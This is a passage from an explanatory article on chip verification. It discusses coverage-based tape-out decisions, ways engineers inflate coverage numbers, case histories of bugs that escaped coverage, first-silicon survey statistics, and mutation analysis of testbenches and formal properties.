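Narain seems right about what anyone can know, since meeting Hardee's conditions doesn't reveal how many bugs are left, and even Malka and Ziv's best forecast covered only bugs that random simulation would find. But it doesn't follow that the schedule should determine when to tape out. Intel drew up its tape-out criteria for the Pentium 4 more than a year in advance, before anyone was under pressure to relax them. It taped out after hitting almost 90% of 2.5 million conditions within units and 75% of 250,000 conditions between them. Intel wanted first silicon that could start an operating system and run applications, so that testing could continue at full speed, and the processor was ready to ship ten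 months later. A team that means to sell its first silicon would need stricter criteria. Hardee makes a similar point about cars and medical devices, where teams also have to trace each requirement and show what happens when hardware fails.

### An invented decision

Suppose a team is verifying a DMA engine, a block that copies data, and tape-out is ten days away. The coverage model has 1,000 bins, all counted equally, and tests have hit 992 of them, or 99.2%. Every test passed last night. The sign-off target is 98%, so the block is ready if the percentage is the only requirement.

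| Open bins | Situation | What the team knows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Transfers larger than this chip's memory | A formal tool proved them unreachable |
| 2 | Overflow of a counter used only for debugging | Reachable, but software can ignore the counter |
| 3 | A memory error arrives while software is cancelling a transfer, for three transfer sizes | Reachable and untested; a fault could overwrite other data |

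The team can exclude the first three bins once someone has checked the assumptions behind the proof. This raises coverage to 992 out of 997 bins, or 99.5%, but does not change the risk. The team can leave the two debug bins open and document them. Almost all the risk is in the last three bins, and the team should ask further questions before signing off.

| Question | Evidence for going ahead | Evidence for waiting |
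|---|---|---|
| Why has no test cancelled a transfer during an error? | The generator rarely cancels; a new directed test does so and passes | A constraint forbids it, so related cases are untested too |
| How did the last bug turn up? | Weeks ago, and new kinds of test have found nothing since | Last week, in the first run of a new kind of test |
| When did the RTL last change? | Before the soak began | Three days ago |
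| Has the coverage model shrunk? | Each deleted bin has a reviewed reason | It had 1,060 bins last month, and nobody can say why |
| Could software avoid a fault here? | Yes, at little cost | No |

Suppose a week's delay costs $1 million and a respin costs $30 million. Waiting a week is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a respin by more than about 3.3 percentage points. Nobody can measure that chance precisely, but the debug counter clearly doesn't justify a delay, while possible data corruption with no workaround might.

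In this case the team doesn't have to choose yet. A directed test for the three bins takes two days, which leaves a week for more random runs with frequent cancellations. If everything passes, the team can tape out on time with two bins open. If the test exposes a bug, fixing it changes the RTL and restarts the soak, and tapeout should slip unless software can safely avoid the fault.

*Coverage closure isn't done when the number hits 100%* recommends presenting the remaining verification work to a manager as a few named scenarios that need a limited amount of work. It accepts that a fixed deadline sometimes takes priority, provided that whoever decides knows the risk.

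### When people work to the number

A coverage target gives a team near its deadline a reason to raise the percentage by the easiest means. Suppose a model has 1,000 bins, 40 of them open, so coverage is 96% and the target is 98%. If an engineer deletes 25 of the open bins as unimportant, coverage becomes 960 out of 975, or 98.5%. Adding 1,000 bins that any random run will hit raises it to exactly 98%. Ibex uses an average in which each coverpoint and cross counts once, which limits the effect of the added bins if they all belong to one coverpoint.

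Litterick, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Coverage* (2015), describes other ways to reach 100%, such as widening a range until it includes an awkward case. In the FIFO model, merging the bins for 15 and 16 words would let a test count as covering "full" without filling the buffer. Litterick, a consultant who has seen many companies' models, thinks deliberate manipulation is rare. Honest mistakes have the same effect and are very common. One is to count a configuration setting as covered once software writes it, even though the design may never use it. A test could write ten settings, use one, and get credit for all ten.

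These mistakes last because nothing breaks. A fault in a generator or checker will probably make tests fail, whereas a faulty coverpoint just reports a better number, and coverage meetings usually discuss only the holes. Litterick therefore recommends three reviews:

- Before anyone writes the coverage code, reviewers check the plan for what each item counts, when it counts it and under what conditions.
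- Once the testbench is mature, but well before the deadline, they compare the code with the plan.
- They then pick a few tests and compare the recorded hits with what happened. If a test sends ten packets through a switch, one with a bad checksum, coverage should show those ten packets and that one error, and nothing else.

Reviewing the plan can also expose design bugs. On a graphics chip, no test had drawn an arc with a length or radius of zero. After consulting the software team, the reviewers added bins for those values. The engineers then had to widen the generator's range to fill the bins, and the new tests found several important bugs.

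Other checks make it harder to relax the sign-off requirements without anyone noticing. OpenTitan's engineers use a public change request to propose moving a block to its next stage, and any reviewer can challenge it. Graphcore reviews its exclusions at every tape-out and adds a question to the certificate whenever a problem nearly gets through.

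## Bugs that survived coverage-driven verification

A team can satisfy every item on its sign-off checklist and still find a bug in the finished chip. Engineers seldom publish details of these bugs, and when they do, they almost never report their coverage before tape-out. Most of the published cases also come from people promoting formal verification, who choose bugs that simulation missed and a formal tool could find. The cases therefore show what kinds of bug get past coverage, but not how often this happens.

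### Six memory commands

Faraday's memory controller, the block with the precharge bug described in the first section, had gone through constrained-random simulation and coverage-driven verification. Hsieh and colleagues call this work extensive but give no final coverage percentage.

The controller drove DDR3 memory chips, each of which has eight banks that store data in rows. To write to a row, the controller first opens it with an "activate" command. Before opening a different row in the same bank, it must close the first one with a precharge command. If the precharge comes too soon after a write, the memory may not have finished storing the data. In Faraday's chip, it sometimes came after 7 clock cycles instead of at least 11. The bug appeared when four conditions held:

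1. Three timing values added up to at least 15 cycles. In this case they came to 7 + 4 + 9 = 20.
2. The controller had received at least four writes in a row, each to a different bank.
3. A write to a fifth bank then entered the command queue while the queue was empty.
4. Another command followed for one of the first four banks, but for a different row.

The bank addresses in this pattern are not rare. If a generator chooses among the eight banks with equal probability, the chance that six commands in a row fit the pattern is

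(7/8 × 6/8 × 5/8) × 4/8 × 4/8 ≈ 10%.

If half of all commands are writes, the first five will all be writes one time in 32, which lowers the overall rate to about one sequence in 300. Months of random simulation should produce plenty of those. Simulation probably missed the bug because of the timing it required. The queue had to be empty when the fifth write arrived, and another command had to follow soon afterwards. A generator that keeps the controller busy seldom lets the queue empty, and one that leaves long gaps seldom sends commands close together.

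An ordinary coverage model would not have revealed the gap. Tests could write to every bank, fill and empty the queue, and precharge every bank without doing these things in the order that mattered. A cross that recorded the bank and type (read or write) of six successive commands would need 16^6 bins, or about 16.8 million, which is more than a hundred times the size of SiCortex's whole coverage model.

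The engineers eventually caught the bug with a simple assertion that a bank must not be precharged in the 11 cycles after a write to it. They let the formal tool vary the bank, the timing, and all the earlier commands. Initialising the controller can take thousands of cycles, far too many for a formal search, so they started the search from the state a simulation had reached after initialisation.

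The two-step search described in the first section then reproduced the bug in under an hour. Its intermediate goal was the first activate command, which the tool reached in 8 cycles, and the violation came 30 cycles later. At the simulation speed given earlier, those 38 cycles take less than a millisecond. Months of simulation left ample time to run this sequence, but the simulator never happened to generate it.

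### Data that looked like a header

Some escaped bugs depend on a particular data value. *Never too late with formal*, by Jain, Gupta and colleagues, describes a bug that Intel found in a manufactured chip, in a bridge that carries register read and write requests. The bridge sends each request around a ring of register blocks, together with a dummy response. When the pair returns, the bridge should discard the request and forward the response to the side that made the request.

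The bridge recognised certain responses by a pattern in the message header, which contained a response code, a source and a destination. By mistake, it compared that pattern with every 32-bit word in the message, including the data. If someone wrote a register value that happened to match, the bridge treated the data as a response and sent out a fake one, which corrupted register data further along.

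The pattern fixes 24 of a word's 32 bits, so about one in 16.8 million uniformly random data words matches it. A coverpoint on the data would probably not have helped, because tests could fill all of SystemVerilog's automatic bins without using a matching value. An engineer reading the specification would also have little reason to list this case, since any data is legal in a register write.

The team seems to have had some warning, because similar register corruption had turned up before tape-out. The designers were therefore unsure whether their fix for the silicon bug was complete. Jain and colleagues needed three person-days to build a formal environment and reproduce the failure. They then found five more ways to trigger it and a separate bug in the response logic that every earlier method had missed.

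Intel's Pentium 4 came close to a much worse escape of this kind. Its floating-point multiplier mishandled certain pairs of operands when rounding up, and random operands would trigger the bug about once in 5 × 10^20 tries. Intel simulated about 2.4 × 10^11 clock cycles before tape-out. Even if each cycle had tried a new random multiplication, the chance of finding the bug would have been about one in two billion. Intel found it through a formal proof, and believed that none of its other checks before manufacture would have caught it. Without the proof, Intel would probably have faced a recall like the one in 1994, when an earlier Pentium made errors in division.

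### Blocks that work separately

Several of the bugs that escaped verification appear only when the timing of otherwise correct blocks coincides in an unusual way. In *Formal Verification Experiences*, Handover, Ayari and Yeung describe a memory controller at a firm they call Company Q. Its control logic sometimes moved a read ahead of a write to the same location, so the read returned old data. The interface control unit, the buffer unit and the memory controller itself all contributed to the fault.

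The manufactured chip failed once every two to eight hours. If it ran at 1 gigahertz, two hours would be 7.2 × 10^12 cycles, which would take about four and a half years to simulate at 50,000 cycles a second. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because random tests usually stress a design harder than ordinary software does and many computers can share the work. Still, simulation never reproduced the failure, even after the engineers knew about it.

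During the investigation, the engineers wrote coverage items for the events that led up to the bug. Simulation triggered the individual events but never the combination seen in the lab. A coverage model with one bin for each event could therefore have reached 100% while missing the bug. After the engineers refined their assertions, a formal tool found the bug through a different sequence of events from the one on the chip. The design failed in several related ways. The team also learned which configurations avoided the failure, which gave it a software workaround while the designers prepared a permanent fix.

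Jain and colleagues report a similar bug in an Intel scheduler that sends each transaction to one of two outputs. Sometimes a transaction must wait and retry because an earlier one has not yet left. If a new transaction arrived at a certain moment during this wait, its data overwrote the stored details of the waiting one. This happened only when several of the scheduler's pipelines lined up in a particular way.

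Simulation engineers reproduced what was probably the same fault by artificially injecting transactions, but this didn't show whether real traffic could cause it. The design had roughly 1.5 million logic gates, and the formal team took four weeks and about 300 hours of work to answer that question. Faraday's one-hour result is therefore a poor guide to how long such searches usually take.

The failures between hardware and software that Siemens EDA points to are harder to document because they may not belong to any single team. In some cases, nobody had written down the required behaviour until the team started up the first silicon. Siemens EDA doesn't give individual case histories, so it is hard to judge how common this is.

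### Wrong answers that no test could recognise

A test can trigger a bug and still pass if the testbench has no check for it. Performance bugs are one example. Ampere, which designs server processors, wants its cores to run programs correctly and at the speed its architects predicted. An ordinary checker tests only correctness, so a design can return correct results, reach full coverage, and still be too slow.

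*Performance Verification of the AmpereOne CPU Core* (Al-Otoom, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ampere checks the core's performance by running the same work on the RTL and on a separate performance model. Ampere looked closely at the branch predictor, which guesses which way a program will go next, and found, among other mistakes, that designers had not updated the size of some prediction tables after the specification changed. A predictor with the wrong table size still lets the processor compute the right results, because the processor discards work based on a wrong guess.

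Ampere developed this method over four generations of its cores, and improvements to it occasionally uncovered performance bugs that had gone undetected in earlier products. The model had faults too. It treated one of the predictor's buffers as unlimited, which was accurate for 99% of behaviour, but a few Java tests filled the real buffer. Ampere found more problems in the design after correcting the model. Al-Otoom and colleagues also warn that the model and the RTL can contain the same mistake, which comparing them would not reveal.

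A wrong specification can also hide a bug, because if the designer and the verification engineer both follow it, the RTL and its checker will agree. OpenHW Foundation's *Verification* reports 38 issues in the user manual for the open-source CV32E40P core before the first RTL freeze, and another 12 before the second. In those 12, the wording could lead a reader to misunderstand an instruction. SemiWiki's summary of a 2022 industry survey divides the functional flaws behind respins into design errors, specification changes and incorrect specifications.

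Sometimes the specification doesn't settle whether something is a bug. Darbari, in *Formal verification of low-power RISC-V processors*, examined zeroriscy, a small processor that its designers had already verified and taped out. While the processor waited for memory access it had requested, the address it was sending could change. Darbari at first reported this as a functional bug. The designers disagreed, because it did not affect the result of any instruction and preventing it would have made the chip larger. They were more receptive when Darbari pointed out that the changing signals wasted power.

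Other faults in zeroriscy were less debatable. One affected the load instruction and could also have created a security weakness, and the designers removed the faulty code from Ibex, the successor that OpenTitan uses. Of 134 checks for deadlock, 77 failed, mostly because of the debug unit. The designers already knew that the unit had problems, so these failures reflect problems they had chosen to tolerate more than bugs their tests had missed. Darbari's company sells formal verification, and the paper gives no coverage figure for the original work.

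The table sorts these cases by their main cause. Several would fit under more than one heading, and the last column is a judgement made with hindsight.

| Case | Main cause | What coverage would have had to record |
|---|---|---|
| Faraday memory controller | A sequence of events | Six commands in order, with the queue empty before the fifth |
| Intel bridge | A situation probably nobody listed | Register data that resembles a response header |
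| Company Q memory controller | Interaction between blocks | Certain events in three units, in combination |
| Intel scheduler | Interaction between pipelines | A new arrival at a particular point in another transaction's wait |
| Ampere performance bugs | A missing check | Coverage alone would not help without a prediction of the correct speed |
| zeroriscy memory address | An unclear specification | Nothing, until someone decided what the rule was |

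An engineer who had seen the bug could write any of the first four items in an afternoon, but beforehand each item was one of millions of equally plausible combinations.

### What found the bugs in CV32E40P

Companies rarely publish how they found their bugs, but CV32E40P's developers did so for both RTL freezes, the first around the end of 2020 and the second in June 2024. The table uses the OpenHW Foundation's counts.

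| How engineers found the issue | Before the first freeze | Between the two freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 18 | 20 |
| Formal verification | 13 | 30 |
| Reading the RTL | 13 | 4, including lint |
| Lint (automatic checks of coding style) | 2 | Counted above |
| Unknown | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 47 | 54 |

Of the 18 issues that simulation found before the first freeze, directed tests found ten, step-and-compare found six, and constrained-random tests found only two. Step-and-compare runs a program on both the RTL and a software model of the processor, and compares the two as they run. These categories mix how engineers wrote a test with how they noticed the fault, so random programs may have contributed to some of the six step-and-compare finds. Whichever method a team uses first will also tend to find the easy bugs. Even so, the count is evidence against the idea that random generation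 finds most bugs. Outside simulation, people reading the code found as many issues as formal tools did.

Formal verification's lead in the second column comes from the problems in the manual mentioned above, which make up 12 of its 30 issues. Without them, it found 18 bugs in the RTL, against 20 from simulation. The developers had also chosen formal tools to check more than 300 added instructions, so the tools had a lot of new logic to find bugs in.

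Many of these bugs came from interactions like those in the Intel scheduler. Thirteen involved floating-point instructions that take several cycles. In eight of the 13, the processor ran a division or another slow operation in the background while it continued with other instructions. When the slow operation wrote its result, it could corrupt whatever instruction was then in progress. The fix for one problem with these slow instructions could make the processor lock up, and simulation caught that as well.

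Engineers found each of the 101 issues in the table before a freeze, so the issues are not necessarily escapes. Those in the second column would count as escapes from the first freeze if they affected features that the first freeze had covered. All 30 formal findings concern the floating-point unit or the added instructions, both of which were new. Most of the simulation findings appear to concern them too, although a few descriptions are too brief to be sure. The record therefore contains no clear case of a serious bug that survived the first freeze.

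Such a bug would probably be easier to trace here than in a commercial processor. OpenHW Foundation's *Core Versions and RTL Freeze Rules* requires engineers who fix a bug in a frozen configuration to document it, change a version number that software can read, and make another freeze release.

Eclipse Foundation's *Adding CV32E40Pv2 Design issues list* (2025) covers the issues raised since the first freeze, four of which were still open. One of the four concerns stepping through a hardware loop with a physical debugger attached. The developers couldn't reproduce the fault and suspected that it might lie in the debugger's software or in a separate debug module, in which case simulating the processor alone would never show it.

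The other is a possible fault in the logic that fetches instructions ahead of time. According to OpenHW Group's *Issues*, a user reported it in January 2021, within weeks of the freeze. The engineer who compiled the Eclipse list discounted it partly because tests had fully covered that module without exclusions, and suggested it might be a performance problem with no visible effect. That may be correct, but full coverage is weak evidence for it, since the FIFO discussed earlier had a serious bug despite 100% coverage. A test or proof aimed at the behaviour the user questioned would have been a better answer.

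### The two numbers that nobody publishes together

To judge coverage as a stopping rule, one would want to know each project's coverage at tape-out and how many functional bugs later turned up in its silicon. Companies have reasons to keep both private, and published accounts usually include at most one of the two.

Intel and AMD publish errata lists for their processors. *RemembERR*, a database of these lists, contains 2,563 entries from 2008 to 2022. Removing duplicates leaves 1,128 distinct bugs, 743 from Intel and 385 from AMD. *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on faster processor testing, gives a combined total of over 2,600 errata and argues that even coverage near 100% doesn't guarantee a correct design. The conclusion is right, but proving it from the errata would also require knowing the coverage each processor had reached.

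lowRISC's *OpenTitan's RTL freeze* reports that code and functional coverage for the OpenTitan project's Earl Grey chip typically exceeded 90%, with more than 40,000 tests running every day. A post about an RTL freeze comes too early to include bugs in the manufactured chip. Intel's account of the Pentium 4 comes closer to giving both coverage and a count of bugs in silicon. It reports coverage at tape-out and describes the first silicon as highly functional, but does not count the logic bugs found in it.

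The Semiconductor Engineering article on bug escapes suggests counting how many faulty first chips had reached 100% code and functional coverage, and offers a guess of "quite a lot". Its own example, a FIFO bug found after 100% coverage, would not be included in that count because an engineer caught it before manufacture.

Even that count would need a comparison group. If 40 out of 100 teams with complete coverage later found a serious functional bug in silicon, compared with 80 out of 100 similar teams that stopped at 85%, closing coverage would seem well worth the effort. Without the second group, the same result would look like a poor record. Case histories can't supply this comparison, because teams rarely write papers about chips that worked.

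### First-silicon success

The best-known industry figure, from the Wilson Research Group surveys, is the share of conventional chip (IC/ASIC) projects whose first silicon was good enough for production. It does not cover FPGAs.

| Survey | First-silicon success | How the survey recruited participants |
|---|---|---|
| Typical result over the 20 years before 2022 | About 30% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | Industry lists |
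| 2024 | 14.4% | A sample provider that screened for relevant experience |
| 2026 | 5% | The same screened approach as in 2024 |

The first two figures come from Siemens' report on the 2022 survey and the last two from its summary of the 2026 survey. According to Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, nobody should treat results from before and after 2024 as exact measurements of the same population, because recruitment changed. The newer surveys appear to include more people responsible for whole systems, who may hear about failures that an engineer working on one block does not. Part of the fall from 24% to 14.4% could therefore come from the change in who answered.

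The fall from 14.4% to 5% is easier to interpret because recruitment stayed the same, but some questions in the 2024 survey had an unusually high number of missing answers. In the 2026 survey, at most about 10% of answers were missing on any question. Siemens EDA reports that 320 of the 604 participants in 2026 worked on IC/ASIC projects and the rest on FPGAs. If all 320 answered this question, 5% is only 16 people. If the 320 were a random sample, the true figure would be between about 3% and 8%, still well below the 2024 result.

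Coverage did not necessarily fail on the other 95% of projects. SemiWiki's summary of the 2022 survey ranks functional flaws first among the causes of respins, followed by analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and manufacturing yield. Closing functional coverage does little to prevent most of these problems. A chip that achieves first-silicon success can also still have bugs, as long as none is serious enough to keep it out of production.

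Harry Foster, who leads the study at Siemens, doesn't think the data supports blaming any one factor, such as the shortage of engineers, schedule pressure, larger designs or poor methods mentioned in the 2026 summary. Siemens EDA's paper also states, "No single survey result identifies the cause of these changes." Foster suspects that the range of things a team must verify has grown faster than the usual definition of verification. Most of the 2026 chips contain processors and run a lot of software, and respondents attributed respins to firmware, safety and security as well as to logic.

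Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives a similar explanation for the 2024 result. AI chips depend on software that changes much faster than the hardware, and they need more verification than their schedules allow. Both accounts are plausible, but testing them would require comparing projects with different amounts of software but otherwise similar designs, which the survey doesn't do.

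### Evidence in coverage's favour

Coverage has also prevented escapes. Engineers searching for coverage holes on Intel's Banias and Pentium 4, as described earlier, found bugs that might otherwise have reached silicon. On CV32E40P, investigating holes in code coverage uncovered two of the simulation issues in the second column, though both were minor and involved missing or unreachable default cases. These examples are good evidence that investigating holes finds bugs, but they don't show that few bugs remain once a coverage target is reached.

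Siemens' *Conclusion*, a post on the 2018 survey, compared FPGA projects that had let a significant bug reach production with those that had not. The projects without escapes had adopted more verification techniques, and the difference was statistically significant. In the 2020 survey, described earlier, 54% of projects without escapes used functional coverage, against 47% of the others.

That gap is smaller than it may sound. Verification Academy's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) reports that 87% of FPGA projects had significant escapes. A rough illustration would be 1,000 projects with that escape rate and the 2020 adoption figures.

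| | Projects with an escape | Projects without one | Share without an escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used functional coverage | 409 | 70 | 15% |
| Did not use it | 461 | 60 | 11% |

Teams that used functional coverage had a better record here, but most still let at least one bug escape. FPGA teams can reprogram a chip after it ships, so they may also accept a risk that would be reckless on a chip that needs new masks to fix a bug.

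The comparison doesn't establish that coverage caused even this small improvement, since well-run teams may both use more techniques and write better RTL. Siemens points out that the survey records only whether a team adopted a technique, not how well the team used it. A project could report using functional coverage even if its list of situations to cover was very poor. If many projects had poor lists, the figures would understate what a good coverage model can achieve.

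Project difficulty could also hide a benefit, because harder projects need more verification and have more opportunities for bugs. Similarly, the 2018 survey found that strict development processes did not clearly reduce escapes among FPGA designs that had to meet safety standards. Foster noted that safety features make a design more complicated to verify. Among conventional chips, smaller designs were less likely to work the first time, probably because their teams had less mature verification processes and more of the designs contained analog circuits.

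Teams can also report only the escapes that someone finds, so a company that tests its finished products thoroughly may report more than one that hardly tests them. A large chip company could produce better evidence from its own records by comparing blocks of similar size and difficulty. For each block, it would need the coverage at tape-out, the quality of the coverage model, and the number of bugs found later under the same amount of silicon testing.

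## Testing whether the testbench would notice a bug

Before a chip is manufactured, a team can learn how good its tests are by breaking the design on purpose and rerunning the tests. If every test still passes, the testbench would probably miss a real bug in the same place.

Simulation finds a bug only if three things happen. A test must activate the bug by running the faulty logic in conditions where it goes wrong. The wrong value must then propagate to a point that the testbench observes, usually an output pin. A checker must then detect the wrong value and report a failure. Brownell points out in *Who's Watching the Watchmen* that code coverage and functional coverage measure only activation. They measure even that loosely. For example, the FIFO test described earlier ran the faulty line without making it go wrong.

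### A scoreboard that only counts

Suppose the FIFO's designer has fixed the lap bit but made a new mistake in both of the lines that store a word:

```systemverilog
mem[wp[3:0]] <= ~din;    // inverts all eight bits
```

Suppose also that the scoreboard only counts. It adds one for each accepted write, subtracts one for each accepted read, and checks that the FIFO reports full and empty at the right times.

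The 34-cycle test writes 23 words to this FIFO and reads back eight. All eight are wrong, but the test passes, and it still runs every line, fills all 20 bins and triggers the assertion about staying full. The same scoreboard would have caught the lap-bit bug if a test had triggered it, because 16 words would have disappeared.

A scoreboard that compared the words would report a mismatch at the first read. But it would miss a fault that damaged only slot 12, because the test reads only slots 0 to 7. The bad word would stay in memory until the simulation ended, so the test would activate the fault without propagating it.

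Tech Design Forums' *The principles of functional qualification* describes an extreme case in which someone replaces all the checking with a line that marks every test as passed, and code coverage stays the same. The article comes from SpringSoft, which at the time sold a tool for finding such weaknesses.

Brownell, an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices, describes a block that generates memory addresses, which the team had verified as thoroughly as it knew how. Code and functional coverage were both 100%, and the tests had run without failures for weeks. One output pin was supposed to switch on only for a particular instruction, and the team had written a test and a checker for it. But the checker never ran, because someone had copied the statement that enabled it from another part of the testbench and never changed it to name the right instruction. The repaired checker found no bug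 in the design, but the team would have missed one before the repair.

### Following a possible error to an output

In 1996, Devadas, Ghosh and Keutzer proposed a coverage metric that includes propagation. It counts a line as covered only if a wrong value computed there could have reached an output. The method attaches a tag to a value to mark it as possibly wrong:

1. The simulator runs a test and records the values in the design.
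2. When a line assigns a value, the tool tags that value as possibly too high or possibly too low. The tag does not specify by how much.
3. The tool follows the tag through every later operation that uses the value, and applies a fixed rule at each one.
4. If the tag reaches an output, the tool marks the original line as observed.
5. The tool does the same for the other assignments and reports the share of lines it has marked.

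The rules follow from what each operation does. An adder passes the tag on. An AND gate passes it only if the other input is 1, because a 0 there forces the output to 0. A multiplexer, which selects one of several inputs, passes a tag only from the selected input. Whether a comparison passes a tag depends on the direction of the error. If x is 120 and the design checks whether x is above 100, a tag for "too high" stops there, because a higher x would still be above 100. A tag for "too low" passes, because a lower x could change the answer, and the method assumes that it does.

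The FIFO's 34-cycle test runs the second `mem` assignment, which handles a read and write when the FIFO is full, exactly once. Line coverage counts the assignment as covered, but observability-based coverage doesn't, because the test never reads the word it stores, the last of the 23.

Tracking tags during simulation was slow, so Fallah, Devadas and Keutzer (1998), in *OCCOM*, split the work into two steps. An ordinary simulator runs a slightly modified copy of the design, and a separate program then traces many tags together through a graph of how data flows between lines. *An Efficient Evaluation and Vector Generation Method for Observability-Enhanced Statement Coverage* later introduced a more efficient calculation and a way to generate tests for statements that remained unobserved.

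These metrics evaluate whether an error could reach a checker, but not whether the checker is good enough to detect it, as Lisherness, Lesperance and Cheng note in *Mutation Analysis with Coverage Discounting*. In the FIFO with inverted data, the ordinary write line would count as observed even though the scoreboard never compares a word.

### Planting faults

Mutation analysis tests activation, propagation and detection together. A tool makes a small change to the design, called a mutant or fault, and checks whether any test that used to pass now fails. Software researchers developed the method in the 1970s, and *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2023) calls it the gold standard for evaluating software tests.

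Certitude, which SpringSoft sold and Synopsys now owns, checks a testbench in three phases. It first lists the faults it can insert and where, and builds a version of the RTL that contains all of them, with a number that selects which one is active. It then runs each test once with the faults off and records which fault locations the test reaches. Finally, it switches on one fault at a time and runs the tests that reach it, shortest first, until one fails.

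Brownell sorts the faults into four classes and works through them in this order:

| Class | What the tool changes | Example in the FIFO |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Fixes an input or output of a module at 0 or 1, or inverts it | `full` is always 0 |
| Reset | Makes the reset condition always true | The FIFO never leaves reset |
| Control | Forces or inverts a condition, or removes a branch | The FIFO accepts writes even when full |
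| Logic | Swaps an operator, or changes bits of a bus | A pointer counts down instead of up |

A testbench that misses a connectivity fault probably lacks a whole checker or test. That gap is worth fixing before inserting subtler faults inside the module, because the effects of those faults may have to pass through the same unchecked connection.

Each fault then gets one of four results:

| Result | What happened | Usual remedy |
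|---|---|---|
| Not activated | No test ran the faulty line | Add a test, or exclude dead code |
| Not propagated | A test ran the line, but the outputs stayed the same | Add tests, or checkers inside the design |
| Not detected | The outputs changed, but every test passed | Add or repair a checker |
| Detected | At least one test failed | None |

With the counting scoreboard, a fault that inverts the FIFO's data would be reported as "not detected", so the engineer would know to look at the checker.

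Some faults can't be detected by any test, because the changed design behaves exactly like the original. Engineers call these equivalent mutants. For example, a tool might change the FIFO's `count == 16` to `count >= 16`, which has no effect because the count never exceeds 16. Tools can remove some equivalent mutants automatically, but engineers have to examine the rest, and the score usually can't reach 100% until the equivalent mutants are excluded.

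A good score also doesn't prove that the tests would find every real bug. Mutation analysis assumes that tests that detect small artificial faults will usually detect real ones too. The lap-bit bug is an exception. If a tool deleted the faulty line or changed its plus sign to a minus, the FIFO would stop being full after the simultaneous read and write, and the assertion would fail. The 34-cycle test therefore detects both of those faults but misses the lap-bit bug on the same line. Brownell claims only that an undetected fault indicates a possible weakness in the testbench.

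### The cost of running it

In the worst case, every test reaches every fault and none detects it. The running time is then

faults × tests × time per test ÷ number of machines.

Brownell calculates that simulating 10,000 faults with 200 tests of 30 seconds each would take ten machines 6 million seconds, or about 69 days. If the first test detected every fault, the job would still take a little over eight hours, 50 times as long as running the tests once.

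The engineers' time can be a bigger problem. Brownell's team needed between an hour and a day to investigate each fault its tests missed. If the tests detect 90% of 10,000 faults, which the team would consider a good result, the engineers still have 1,000 to investigate. The team therefore stops the tool after five undetected faults, fixes the causes and starts it again.

### What a chip company and a university found

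Analog Devices had been signing off blocks at 100% code and functional coverage, and its engineers expected to find few or no undetected faults. Over a year and a half, they tried Certitude on more than ten projects and found weaknesses in every testbench. Brownell gives results for four of the projects.

| Design | Faults with a result | Not propagated | Not detected | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
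| Peripheral block | 866 | 74 | 30 | 88% |
| Part of a processor | 5,685 | 411 | 16 | 92% |
| Memory controller | 424 | 102 | 23 | 71% |
| Small complete chip | 2,811 | 1,496 | 309 | 36% |

The last column isn't a fair score for a whole design. When tests miss a fault, the tool sets related faults aside until someone deals with the missed one, and in three of the four designs most faults had no result yet. The small chip also had the oldest style of testbench, with mostly directed tests.

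The causes are more informative than the percentages. In nearly every design, some output pins had no checker, but coverage reports had shown them as covered because they switched between 0 and 1 during the tests. Most testbenches applied reset only at the start of a test. Many checkers confirmed that something happened when it should, but didn't check whether it also happened when it shouldn't.

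Mutation analysis gives Analog Devices better information for sign-off, but deadlines affect how much of it the team acts on. The team now requires zero "not activated" and zero "not detected" faults at sign-off, after waivers. It also aims for under 10% "not propagated" faults, but often waives this target when time is short. Under heavy schedule pressure, it limits the detection requirement to connectivity faults.

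Lisherness and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, used Certitude on a serial port whose testbench came from a tool vendor. The tests had hit 842 of the 846 functional bins (99%). Certitude discarded the faults it classified as uninteresting or untestable, and the tests detected 1,133 of the remaining 1,279 (89%).

To find out what the missed faults meant, the researchers compared functional coverage with and without each fault. If a fault stopped a test from hitting a bin and no checker detected the fault, they no longer counted the bin as covered. They call this coverage discounting. Discounting removed only three bins, so coverage still rounded to 99%, but two of the three belonged to loopback, a mode in which the port receives its own output. Several tests used loopback, and three were specifically about it. None compared the data that came back with the data sent,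 so all three would have passed even if the designer had never implemented the feature.

The same method removed 652 of the 2,091 covered bins on an open-source processor. One cause was a checker that searched each test's output for a single value meaning "passed". That worked for programs that checked their own results, but one test apparently relied on the checker to compare its whole output. Changing the checker to compare the whole output restored 127 bins.

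SpringSoft had an interest in good results. Analog Devices and the university were users of the tool, although Brownell thanks two of the vendor's employees for their help. These results show that specific checks were missing despite high coverage, and engineers could confirm each case by reading the testbench. They don't show how many bugs would have reached silicon without mutation analysis.

### Testing a set of formal properties

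Formal verification has a similar weakness. A tool may prove every property an engineer has written, but there may be too few properties. Planted faults can reveal this. If someone changes how the RTL behaves and every property still holds, the properties allow both the old behaviour and the new one.

Busch's *An Efficient Methodology for Mutation-Coverage-Collection of Formal-Property-Checking* describes how the chipmaker Infineon does this with Certitude and a formal tool from OneSpin. Certitude adds an input to the design that can switch on any of the planted faults. An engineer then reruns the formal tool's proof of a property, on the assumption that at most one fault is active and that it stays active throughout.

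If the proof fails, the counterexample identifies a fault that the property detects. If the proof succeeds, the property can't detect any of the faults still on the list, and the tool stops trying the property on them. One proof can therefore rule out thousands of fault-property pairs that a simulator would have to run separately. But the added logic makes the design larger and the proofs slower. For designs with tens of thousands of faults and several hundred properties, the process takes a few days to a few weeks.

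For sign-off, Infineon requires its properties to detect 100% of the faults in code that is reachable and not redundant. Engineers can make exceptions only with a written reason and an individual risk analysis. The company also uses Certitude to sign off simulation. It cross-checks its formal results with Quantify, a separate OneSpin product with the same purpose. Busch says the two agree well, but does not report how many missing properties or design bugs the method has exposed.

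Properties can get a perfect score and still describe the wrong behaviour. The earlier property that only restates the FIFO's faulty line would score well. If a tool changes how the slot number advances, that property fails, and the tool counts the fault as detected.

Planted faults can't reveal a missing feature either, because a missing feature has no code to plant a fault in. Busch accepts that full coverage of the code can't guarantee the intended behaviour, because it doesn't test whether the engineers captured the specification correctly and completely. Someone has to check that against the requirements.

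### Do higher coverage scores mean more bugs found?

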